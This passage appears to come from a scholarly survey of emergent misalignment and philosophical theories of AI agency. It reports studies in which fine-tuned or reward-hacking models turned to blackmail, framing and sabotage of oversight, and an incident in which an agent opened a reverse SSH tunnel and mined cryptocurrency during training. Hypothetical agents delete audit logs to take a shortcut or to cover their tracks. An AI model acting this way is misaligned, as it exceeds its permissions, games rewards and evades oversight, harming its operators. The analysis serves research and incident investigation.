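Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned each copy of the model on one kind of answer, then gave it 44 test prompts. A grading model checked the responses for intent to harm or control people and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct ones did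 not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

The same thing happened when the team rewarded a reasoning model for producing wrong answers instead of supplying them. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something the model already contains. They found a candidate, a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned. The pattern partly explains malicious behaviour that no training example had taught.

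Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment, but the results depended heavily on small properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but this was largely due to the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This is a reason for caution about the quick cure that Wang and colleagues also report, which took only 200 harmless examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which scores shifted substantially when different judges graded identical outputs, and it treats the reason for such broad effects as an open question.

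The effect may be partly predictable, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning and could predict from it how the models would score on them afterwards. This makes "unforeseeable" too strong a word, although a statistical forecast is not a derivation in Bedau's sense.

Models that become misaligned also describe themselves as more misaligned. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then asked each model to describe itself in terms such as good or evil and harmless or harmful, without showing it any of its own answers. The average self-rating for misalignment,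 on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.04 to 0.53, then fell to 0.19 after further training on correct answers. Across 15 models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

Vaugrante and colleagues call this self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that a model whose training has made it talk like a villain also talks that way about itself. The self-ratings were also least reliable after retraining, when a developer would most want to use them. The retrained trivia models rated themselves at only 0.14, but their measured harmfulness was still 0.43, compared with about 0.07 for the original models.

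### Misalignment from learned cheating

In those experiments, researchers deliberately supplied or rewarded bad answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that broad misalignment can also follow when a model learns reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Jose and Stastny independently replicated this in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints on cheating, such as ending the program early. They trained five copies in each condition.

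Three evaluations followed: a broad automated audit, a test in which the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and a test in which it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. The training had not rewarded blackmail or framing anyone. Copies that had learned to cheat ended with average misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, on a scale where higher is worse. Copies that never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise.

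The scores changed when Jose and Stastny added a line to the training prompt that described the cheating as acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same as models that had not learned to cheat. It learned something different from the two versions of the training even though both rewarded the same conduct, so an investigator could not work out everything a model had learned from even a complete record of rewards.

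Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the same attitude in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed approval of reward hacking, but after it learned to cheat, its scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no documents. The evidence for the one-line remedy is also mixed, since another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

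Calling the result of a replication emergent is a little odd. Jose and Stastny set out to produce misalignment, so they foresaw it and, for the purposes of the experiment, wanted it. The misalignment was emergent only in the sense that the model was not trained to show it. A company that ended up with the same weights by accident could also call the behaviour unintended. Whether behaviour is unintended depends on what the developer intended, which cannot be established by examining the model alone.

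### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The Alibaba team's report also contains one of the best-known cases of supposedly emergent behaviour. Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured server. But the violations kept happening, at times that matched episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside machine in past the firewall, and had used the team's processors for mining.

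According to *Let It Flow*, the task prompts did not ask for any of this and the tasks did not require it. The team calls the episodes "instrumental side effects" of tool use during reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous, because an instrumental act is a means to an end and a side effect is unintended. The agent may have mined to obtain resources for a task. Or it may have been trying commands more or less at random and happened to start a miner, which would be closer to an accident. The team published no reasoning by the agent, no reward records for those episodes and no account of where the proceeds would have gone, any of which might have helped to decide between these explanations.

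It is also unclear which model was responsible. The team mentions reinforcement learning, but the account appears in a part of the report about collecting training data, for which several models worked through the tasks. The agent may have been ROME in training or one of the models that produced examples for it.

Press coverage filled some of these gaps. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) says the agent "went rogue" and started a side hustle. Heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* credits ROME with "a mind of its own" and adds that the researchers ruled out prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads). The team made the narrower claim that the events were not triggered by prompts requesting mining or tunnelling, and it describes no search for hostile text in the files the agent opened. Semafor's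 *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case to "convergent instrumental goals", which are aims that help with almost any other aim, such as gaining resources. That explanation is possible, but the team published no test of it.

The team says it neither foresaw nor intended the mining. It is unknown whether training reinforced the behaviour, because some episodes that included mining may have earned a reward for other reasons. "Emergent" therefore adds little to the team's account, and it can mislead readers who take it for an explanation. The team's response was more informative than the label. It wrote new tasks with hidden security hazards, along with example solutions that avoided them, and used these in later training. Until then, the team had wanted its agents to stay inside the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, but had largely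 relied on the sandbox itself to keep them there.

### Who intended it?

An agent's harmful act can be both intended and emergent, although people often ask which of the two it was. The words are opposites only if they refer to the same party. "Emergent" means that the developer didn't intend the outcome, but the system may still have been trying to bring it about. The developer and the system can each have intended the outcome or not, which gives four possibilities. The audit-log story can illustrate them with one new version, the hidden upload.

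| | System intended the outcome | System did not intend it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer intended it | Dropped rule: the agent clears out large, unopened files, as its developer trained it to do | Hidden upload: the agent runs a clean-up tool to free space, and the developer has secretly built the tool to send it a list of the files |
| Developer did not intend it | Shortcut: the agent deletes irreplaceable logs to finish the job | Stray command: a careless wildcard catches the audit folder |

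Everything in the bottom row is emergent, but only the stray command is an accident from everyone's point of view. The coding agent that wiped a user's drive, apparently through a syntax error, belongs in the same cell. The Alibaba case also belongs in the bottom row, but the published evidence doesn't show which column it belongs in. The section on intention covers the separate question of what it takes for a system to intend something.

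The grid has two limits. The cover-up falls in the same cell as the shortcut because the grid doesn't record whether the system's aim came from its task. An event's place in the grid also depends on how an investigator describes the outcome. In the dropped-rule case, the developer intended the agent to delete large, unopened files but had never heard of this company's audit logs. If the investigator describes the outcome as "the loss of the audit logs", the same event moves down a row.

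### Testing the taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks gathered from published frameworks, codes each risk by the entity that causes it (human or AI), by whether the outcome is intentional and by whether it occurs before or after deployment. This simple coding distinguishes the shortcut (AI, intentional) from the stray command (AI, unintentional), but it records only one party's intention. The dropped rule and the shortcut are both coded as AI, intentional and after deployment, although only one of the agents worked as its developer intended. Similarly, the coding records only one time, although in both cases the habit formed in training and the harm came later.

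Chen and colleagues use a more formal scheme. They treat an agent as a function that takes a scenario (a context, a request and a set of tools) and returns an action. Loss of control occurs whenever the agent takes an action that human ethical norms don't allow. They call this misuse if the scenario is malicious or someone has intentionally compromised the agent. Otherwise, it is malfunction if the agent is functionally unreliable and misalignment if it is reliable. Under this scheme, the stray command is a malfunction and the shortcut is misalignment, which seems right.

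Other cases are harder to classify. Chen and colleagues classify emergent misalignment as misuse because they assume that somebody corrupted the model deliberately. But a developer could fine-tune a model on bad car advice without noticing that the advice was bad. This would not be misuse under the definition, even though the weights could be identical to those from a deliberate attack. They also classify misgeneralisation as malfunction, but they describe the agent as still competent and pursuing the wrong objective, which sounds more like misalignment.

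Their scheme improves on the grid in one respect, because it lists motives for misalignment. It separates avoiding oversight, which includes deleting logs, from minimising effort by taking shortcuts, so it classifies the cover-up and the shortcut differently. In their tests of 21 agents, however, the researchers built each scenario around a motive and told the judging model what it was. A positive result therefore shows that the agent took the harmful action in that setting, but does not establish that it had the motive.

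Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, instead treat misalignment as one kind of malfunction and call the remaining kinds "pure malfunctions". If an agent deliberately took a harmful shortcut, they would say it had malfunctioned, while Chen and colleagues would say it had not. A company that announces a malfunction after an incident may therefore be admitting to misalignment or denying it, depending on which definition it is using.

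Misalignment can also come from design choices, without any emergent behaviour. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, call a system misaligned if its traits differ from those that workers would have preferred for the task, for instance if it is fast when they wanted explanations. They identified 286 workplace incidents in a public database and compared the systems' traits with the preferences of 202 workers and 197 developers. By their count, developers' design choices could account for 74% of the misaligned tasks. The evidence for this is indirect, because the developers surveyed had not necessarily built the systems involved. Still, a system can work as its developer intended and be misaligned with the people who have to use it.

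A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025 includes most of these readings in its definition of loss of control. The definition, which Stix and colleagues quote, covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, changes safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, pursues goals different from theirs or subverts oversight, among other things. The stray command, the shortcut and the cover-up would each meet at least one of these conditions, if the harm were serious enough for the bill to apply. Such a broad definition is less likely to miss a serious incident, but a developer could not learn from a finding of "loss of control" alone whether to fix a delete command, a scoring rule or a goal.

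## What makes something an action: philosophical theories of agency

Saying that a system acted on its own implies that it acted. Suppose the company's disk fails overnight while the agent is tidying a temporary folder, and the failure destroys the audit logs. The agent didn't delete the logs, so none of the five readings applies. In a passage philosophers still quote, Wittgenstein asked what more there is to raising my arm than my arm going up. If someone tickles a sleeper, the sleeper's arm may go up, and the movement can look the same as when a person raises an arm, but the sleeper hasn't done anything.

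In philosophy, an agent is anything with the capacity to act. Engineers use the word for a kind of software, so it is an open question whether a language-model agent is an agent in the philosophical sense.

### The standard theory

The most widely accepted answer goes back to a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains, Davidson held that people act because of a "primary reason", a desire for some end and a belief that the action will achieve it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting both a haircut and a cream soda, and believes he can get both there. Either desire, paired with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. Davidson argued that the desire for a haircut and the matching belief explain the trip only because they caused it. Later causal theorists added intention as a separate state,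 since a person who wants clean teeth won't go to the dentist until they intend to.

An event can be an action even if the agent didn't intend everything it involved. Someone who flips a switch to turn on the light may also alert a burglar without meaning to. Davidson, following Elizabeth Anscombe, treated flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar as descriptions of one event, which is an action because it is intentional under at least one of them. So if a software agent can act at all, destroying the audit logs in the stray-command version was something it did, because it intentionally ran the command that destroyed them, even though it didn't intend to destroy them.

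Davidson's point about causes also distinguishes the shortcut from the cover-up. Deleting the logs frees space and removes evidence, and an agent's context could contain both facts. The difference is which fact led the agent to issue the command. A chain of thought that mentions only disk space doesn't establish which one did, just as Larry could talk about haircuts on his way to buy a soda.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, on the standard theory a being can act intentionally if it has the right functional organisation, so that its beliefs, desires and intentions would cause the right events in the right way. This does not require a brain. A language-model agent has internal states that depend on its input and cause its commands, but whether any of these states are beliefs or desires remains undecided.

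There is some evidence that AI models have states that resemble beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board. Freire and colleagues caution that finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. The experiment partly addresses this concern, because the model's behaviour changed when the researchers altered the representation. Freire and colleagues nevertheless see no strong evidence that AI systems have genuine intentionality. A representation of a board is also at most something like a belief, and the standard theory requires something like a desire as well.

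*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI agents "are not known to have mental states as historically discussed" and takes this to suggest that they lack genuine agency. The inference is weak, because AI agents could have such states without anyone knowing it.

### Deviant causal chains

Davidson also found a serious problem with the theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would justify, but he never chose to let go. In another of Davidson's cases, a gunman's shot misses his victim by a long way but stampedes some wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman did act, but it seems wrong to say that he killed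 the victim intentionally.

Something like the climber's case could happen with software. Suppose an agent, while reasoning about the full disk, writes out the command that would delete the audit logs and starts to consider whether to run it. Because of a bug, the scaffolding treats this text as a tool call and runs the command. The agent's goal and its information about the folder caused the deletion, but the agent had not decided to delete anything. The logs would have been lost even if its next sentence had called them irreplaceable. The list of executed commands would look the same as in the shortcut case. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need the model's raw output and a record of what the scaffolding passed to the tools.

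Philosophers have proposed several repairs to the theory. One requires that the intention to do something be the immediate cause of doing it. Another requires that the movement be sensitive to feedback. The climber's movement lacks this sensitivity, because his hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch that made letting go pointless. A third, for cases like the stampede, requires that the outcome roughly follow the agent's plan.

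The feedback requirement correctly handles the scaffolding bug, because the same thing would have happened to the logs whatever the agent had concluded. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify "the right way", and philosophers still disagree about it. But an investigator can recognise that something bypassed the agent's decision without a definition that covers every counterexample.

### Guidance

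In 1978 Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the agent guides it as it occurs. He thought causal theorists were wrong to focus on what came before the movement. Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. A driver who is content with the speed and direction of a car coasting downhill is still guiding it if they can intervene. Guidance doesn't require sophisticated reasoning either. A walking spider guides the movement of its legs, unlike a spider whose legs a boy is moving with strings, even if spiders have no reasons for anything.

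Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, treats cases like the climber's as grounds for replacing the causal theory with an account based on guidance, because the climber lacks control. Some causal theorists have instead added guidance to their accounts. Kieran Setiya, for example, requires that a desire continue to guide behaviour towards its object after causing it.

Over a whole run, a language-model agent meets Frankfurt's condition fairly well. It lists the contents of a folder, reads the result and tries something else if a command fails. It has much less control within a single command. Once a delete command with an overly broad wildcard has started, the model typically does nothing more until the tool returns its output. But someone who throws a stone at a window also loses control of the stone on release, and we still say they broke the window.

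Frankfurt distinguished movements that a person guides from those guided by a mechanism inside the person, such as the widening of the pupils in dim light. Similarly, if scaffolding code automatically retries a failed deletion, the retry is like the pupils widening. If the model reads the error message and looks for a password with broader access, the model is guiding what happens. But this comparison treats the model as the agent and the scaffolding as a mechanism, and we can't determine from Frankfurt's account where to draw that boundary.

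### Minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) define agency without mentioning beliefs or desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an agent is a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. Even a bacterium qualifies, because it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and has a goal that nobody gave it, to continue existing.

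A language-model agent adjusts its behavior in response to what its tools return, so it arguably does something by itself. Whether it is a unified entity is less clear, because many instances can share the same weights. It does not meet the requirement that an agent's norms come from the agent itself. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that minimal agency involves metabolism, the process by which an organism maintains itself, and conclude that artificial systems do not yet have it. Telling an agent to keep itself running wouldn't change this, because the goal would come from the instruction.

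On this view, a bacterium swimming towards food is acting, but the agent that invented people to pressure a volunteer in the UK AI Security Institute's test was not. It would be strange for an incident report to say that the agent did not act. The definition makes more sense as an account of whether anything is at stake for the system itself, so it is more relevant to whether a system can have its own goals than to whether it did something.

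### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thinks it is appropriate to attribute a goal to a system when doing so best predicts its behaviour. Taking what he calls the intentional stance means treating the system as if it had beliefs and goals, and expecting it to do what would make sense given them. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing what its circuits are doing.

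Writers disagree about how much the intentional stance commits anyone to. Freire and colleagues describe it as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, builds on Dennett's account but holds that the stance reveals objective patterns in behaviour.

A language-model agent easily meets Dennett's condition. If we assume that the agent in the shortcut wants free space, we can predict that it will look for large folders. But after an incident, we can too easily find a goal that makes sense of what the agent did. A better test is whether the goal predicts new behaviour better than a simpler description does. Dung points out that saying a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right adds nothing useful. In the cover-up, by contrast, the agent's goal of hiding its record predicts the deletions in later, unrelated tasks,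 which the goal of freeing disk space does not.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, says a system has agency to the extent that it robustly adapts across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. Ward finds the evidence about language models mixed, in part because irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's behaviour. The more an agent's behaviour depends on such features, the less its supposed goals help predict what it will do.

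### Learning from consequences

Patrick Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which uses examples of correct output, are not. Both kinds learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, which meets Fred Dretske's earlier criterion for agency. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to instrumental value. The system learns to use its outputs' effects on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. For example, it can learn to make a move that gains nothing immediately but leads to a useful position.

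Developers usually train language models in both ways. By Butlin's criterion, a model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, but rewarding it for completing tasks with many steps could make it one. But suppose a developer trains a second model to imitate transcripts of a reward-trained agent. The two models might delete the audit logs after identical reasoning, though only the original would have learned from rewards. An investigator would have little reason to say that only one of them acted.

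In a later paper, Butlin argues that some reinforcement learning systems even act for reasons. These systems use a model of their environment to predict the result of each action, and they choose actions by the value of the predicted results. They therefore represent facts that count in favour of their actions, and act on those facts. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control. Acting for reasons, in the sense most philosophers have in mind, may also require the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

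Even so, it is worth testing whether behavior is under goal-directed control, because it could be habit instead. Psychologists might train a rat to press a lever for food, make that food less attractive to the rat, and then see whether it still presses. Similarly, an investigator could tell a copy of the audit-log agent that a much larger disk has been installed. If the agent kept deleting old files, that would suggest a habit, although it might instead have failed to process the message.

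*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a related ability, modeling what would happen if one acted differently, as the essence of agency, and allows that artificial systems could have it. An agent can have this ability without always using it. The agent in the stray-command version, for example, might have been able to work out what its wildcard would match but not done so.

### Agency in degrees

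Dung also proposes replacing the single test for agency with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek certain states and maintain them despite disturbances.
- Autonomy is the ability to start activity without prompting and to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time.
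- Intentionality, in Dung's sense, is the ability to act for reasons.

Only goal-directedness is necessary for being an agent at all. Dung thinks a language model without tools has the minimal goal of predicting text accurately. But it lacks autonomy because it runs only when prompted, and it lacks efficacy because it only produces text. Connecting the model to a command line gives it some efficacy. Running it on a schedule, as the software behind most Moltbook agents does, gives it something closer to autonomy, although the scheduler starts each run.

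None of the five dimensions requires consciousness. Dung leaves it out on purpose because consciousness is very hard to investigate, and including it would make it equally hard to tell which systems are agents.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy here means only freedom from outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so controlling a simulation counts for less than controlling physical equipment. Goal complexity is how well the system can break a goal into parts and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. Like Dung, they do not require humanlike mental states. They rate three systems as follows.

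| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same level of autonomy, but only Claude could damage a company's server. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, because it drives without human control and its mistakes have physical effects. Efficacy also depends on the tools people connect to a model, so the same model can have different profiles in different products.

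These levels can help an investigator assess the decision to deploy an agent. At autonomy level 3, a system can do most tasks independently but relies on its principal for critical decisions. An administrator who runs such an agent unattended overnight leaves it without the person who is supposed to make those decisions.

### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program then typically samples one at random according to those probabilities.

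Keshet begins with the premise that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency". To hold people responsible for an act is to treat it as something they can answer for, justify or repudiate. A deliberate lie expresses such a commitment, but harm caused during an epileptic seizure does not. This premise is plausible, but it limits what the argument can show. A toddler who empties a drawer can't answer for it but has still emptied it. Alfred Mele has made a similar point against theories that expect too much of agents, arguing that someone who takes part in an action in a defective way still takes part. So even if language models cannot be responsible for anything, it doesn't follow that they cannot act without the further premise that only beings who can answer for their actions can act.

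The next premise is that commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action. Intentionality here means being about something, rather than intending to do something. If I see a dog in the yard, my thought is about the dog, and it has that meaning for me. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Self-attributed action means recognising one's actions as one's own.

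It is unclear what a state needs in order to have meaning "for the system itself". If it needs consciousness, the premise makes agency depend on something nobody knows how to detect. Dung's account suggests that agency can be defined without consciousness. An investigator can ask which system deleted the logs, and what it was trying to achieve, without knowing whether the deletion meant anything to the system. If meaning requires less, such as using information to guide one's own behaviour regardless of how anyone interprets that information, an agent that reads a list of folders and acts on it may qualify.

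Keshet also identifies this kind of agency with the free will that responsibility requires. This premise isn't needed, because the conclusion about responsibility follows from the others.

The last premise is that language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. Keshet argues that they learn statistical patterns in text rather than meaning, and that they have no unified point of view from which to endorse what they write. A model may say that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. Keshet argues that chains of thought don't change this, because the model produces them in the same way as any other text.

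The main philosophical objection comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of the causal role it plays, whatever it is made of. If so, learned statistics could in principle give a model states that play those roles. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This reply works better against behaviourists, who care only about behaviour, than against functionalists, who care about the organisation that produces it. Describing a model as a mapping from inputs to probabilities leaves out that organisation, and describing a brain as firing neurons would leave out choices too.

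Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. It covers only learning to predict human text, and Keshet says that sampling plays no part in training. But as Ward notes, developers typically then use reinforcement learning, which scores attempts sampled from the model. Keshet also argues that models trained only on text know words solely through their relations to other words. An agent that runs a command and reads the result has at least some contact with the world beyond text, though much less than a person has.

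Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, since randomness alone doesn't make an output anyone's decision. But sampling often has little effect on the output. Suppose that after reading the list of folders, the model gives the next piece of the delete command a probability of 99.9%. The random draw then makes almost no difference, and if the model made a choice, it did so in the computation that produced the 99.9%. Developers can also remove the randomness by having the program always take the most probable token. So we can't tell from the sampling alone whether the model chooses.

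### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi agrees with sceptics that AI systems lack understanding but still regards them as agents. He describes AI as agency without intelligence, because engineers have built systems that can complete tasks without being intelligent. In 2004, Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed three conditions for an artificial agent, none of which mentions understanding: it must interact with its environment, be able to change its state without an external stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which it responds.

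Floridi and Sanders argue that whether a system meets the conditions for agency depends on the level at which someone describes it. Suppose an agent stops using a command after it fails. An administrator who sees only the agent's behaviour could say that it has changed its rules. An engineer who knows that the weights are fixed could say that the same rule is producing a different output because the context has changed. Both descriptions are accurate, so two investigators could disagree about whether the system is an agent without disagreeing about any of the facts.

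Other sceptics about machine minds have found ways to describe what these systems do. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, within objectives and limits that people set. Mitchell and colleagues rank AI agents by who controls each part of the work. At the top of their scale, the model writes and runs new code, and they list only the system as being in control. One can therefore say that the software did something without claiming that it has beliefs or desires, but agency in this thin sense is not evidence that it intended the result.

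### A threshold or a profile?

An investigator could use a low threshold for action, based on guidance and sensitivity to feedback, and ask whether the event would have changed appropriately if the system had processed its situation differently. The disk failure and the deletion caused by the scaffolding bug do not meet this threshold. All five versions of the audit-log story do. The stray command is included because an agent that had checked the wildcard would have written a different command. A thermostat that turns on the heating would also pass, so the threshold can establish that a system did something but not that it has a mind or deserves blame.

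More demanding thresholds are less useful for this purpose, because every language-model agent tends to fall on the same side of them. None has the metabolism that Barandiaran and colleagues require, and almost all are easier to predict from Dennett's intentional stance. The standard theory might eventually distinguish between agents, but only once there is a better way to tell which internal states count as beliefs and desires.

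Profiles distinguish between agents, but not between the things one agent might do. All five versions of the audit-log story could involve agents with identical levels on all of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions. The profile would help show whether it was reasonable to leave the agent alone overnight, but it couldn't show whether the agent meant to delete the logs or whose goal the deletion served.

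## Formal tests for agency and goal-directedness

The intentional stance suggests a test: whether attributing a goal to a system predicts its behaviour better than a simpler description does. The test is vague until someone specifies how to score the predictions and what counts as simpler. Machine-learning researchers have done this in several ways, and an investigator can apply their definitions without deciding whether the system has beliefs or desires.

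### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description of the same system. A device description is a rule that gives the probability of each output, based on the inputs and outputs so far. An agent description consists of a goal and the prediction that the system will usually take one of the best actions for that goal, with some rate of mistakes. The observer calculates how probable the system's behaviour is under each kind, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent.

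Suppose the audit-log agent chooses between two folders at each of ten steps. Describing it as an agent that wants free space gives each choice it made a probability of 0.8, while the best description of it as a device gives each choice 0.5. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, under the agent description and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, under the device description. The first probability is about 110 times the second, so an observer who began with even odds should now assign the agent description a probability of about 99%.

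The two descriptions may not deserve even starting odds, because one may be more complicated. Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a description's starting weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the agent description is ten bits longer, it starts at odds of 1 to 1,024 (2¹⁰). The same ten steps then bring the odds to 110 to 1,024, so the probability of "agent" is about 10%. After 15 such steps the odds would be roughly even, and after 25 the probability would be back at 99%. The starting assumption therefore matters less as the observer sees more behaviour. But an incident may include few relevant steps, and in most versions of the audit-log story a single command destroys the logs.

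Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons, any of which could be its goal. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description predicted its path better. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of "agent". It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

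Two other results show the method's limits. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description fitted the moves better than the device description only if it allowed the goal to change, so the result depends on which descriptions the observer thought to include. In another run, the triangle made 100 random moves, and the method rated it 92% likely to be a device. Both kinds of description fitted those moves badly, but the method can only compare them with each other.

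### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies two problems with this approach. If a system has very few possible behaviours, a list of what it does is already so short that adding a goal can't make it shorter. The approach is also based only on what the system actually did, not what it would do in different circumstances. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

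"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. The paper gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Because the floor is icy, the mouse lands on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the opposite side the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%.

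Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Choosing left now gives it a 70% chance of the cheese. If the mouse learns about the ice over repeated trials and switches to left, it meets the definition. Kenton and colleagues developed algorithms that use many such changes to identify which variables are decisions and what goals those decisions serve.

An investigator could do something similar with the audit-log agent by changing one fact, stating it in the agent's context, and replaying the night's work. In one set of replays, deleting the logs frees no space, because they are on a separate disk. In another, deleting them frees space but hides nothing, because the auditors already have a copy. Given what the story stipulates about each version, the agents should behave as follows.

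| Version | Deleting the logs frees no space | Deleting the logs hides nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | leaves the logs | deletes the logs |
| Cover-up | deletes the logs | leaves the logs |
| Stray command | deletes the logs | deletes the logs |

In the stray-command version, neither change saves the logs, because the agent deletes them without evaluating what that would achieve. The system may still be an agent, since it would presumably try something else if emptying the temporary folder freed no space. The test therefore shows whether a system's behaviour responds to its effects, and which effects it responds to.

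Formal tests can also help separate ends from means. Kenton and colleagues cut a variable off from its later effects and check whether the system still responds to it. A similar test is to give a larger disk to an agent that has been deleting files. If the agent stops deleting them once nobody needs the space, it was freeing space as a means to something else.

The definition is harder to apply to a system that has finished learning. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned through reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its developer has frozen it, because it can't adapt if the effects of its actions change. They count the training process as the agent instead, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. A language model's weights are also normally frozen, but the model may respond at once to a change described in its context.

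Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, accept this as a form of adaptation. Their definition of "functional agency" builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition and requires that a system generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. Functional agency concerns a system's freedom in choosing means to a given goal, so a system can have it without having any goal of its own. They judge that a language model adapts only through context, without updating its parameters or reflecting on its strategy, and represents correlations rather than the effects of interventions. They also argue that interaction with tools, people and other agents can increase the whole system's agency.

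### Improvement over chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also uses prediction, but produces a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random. The goal is written as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

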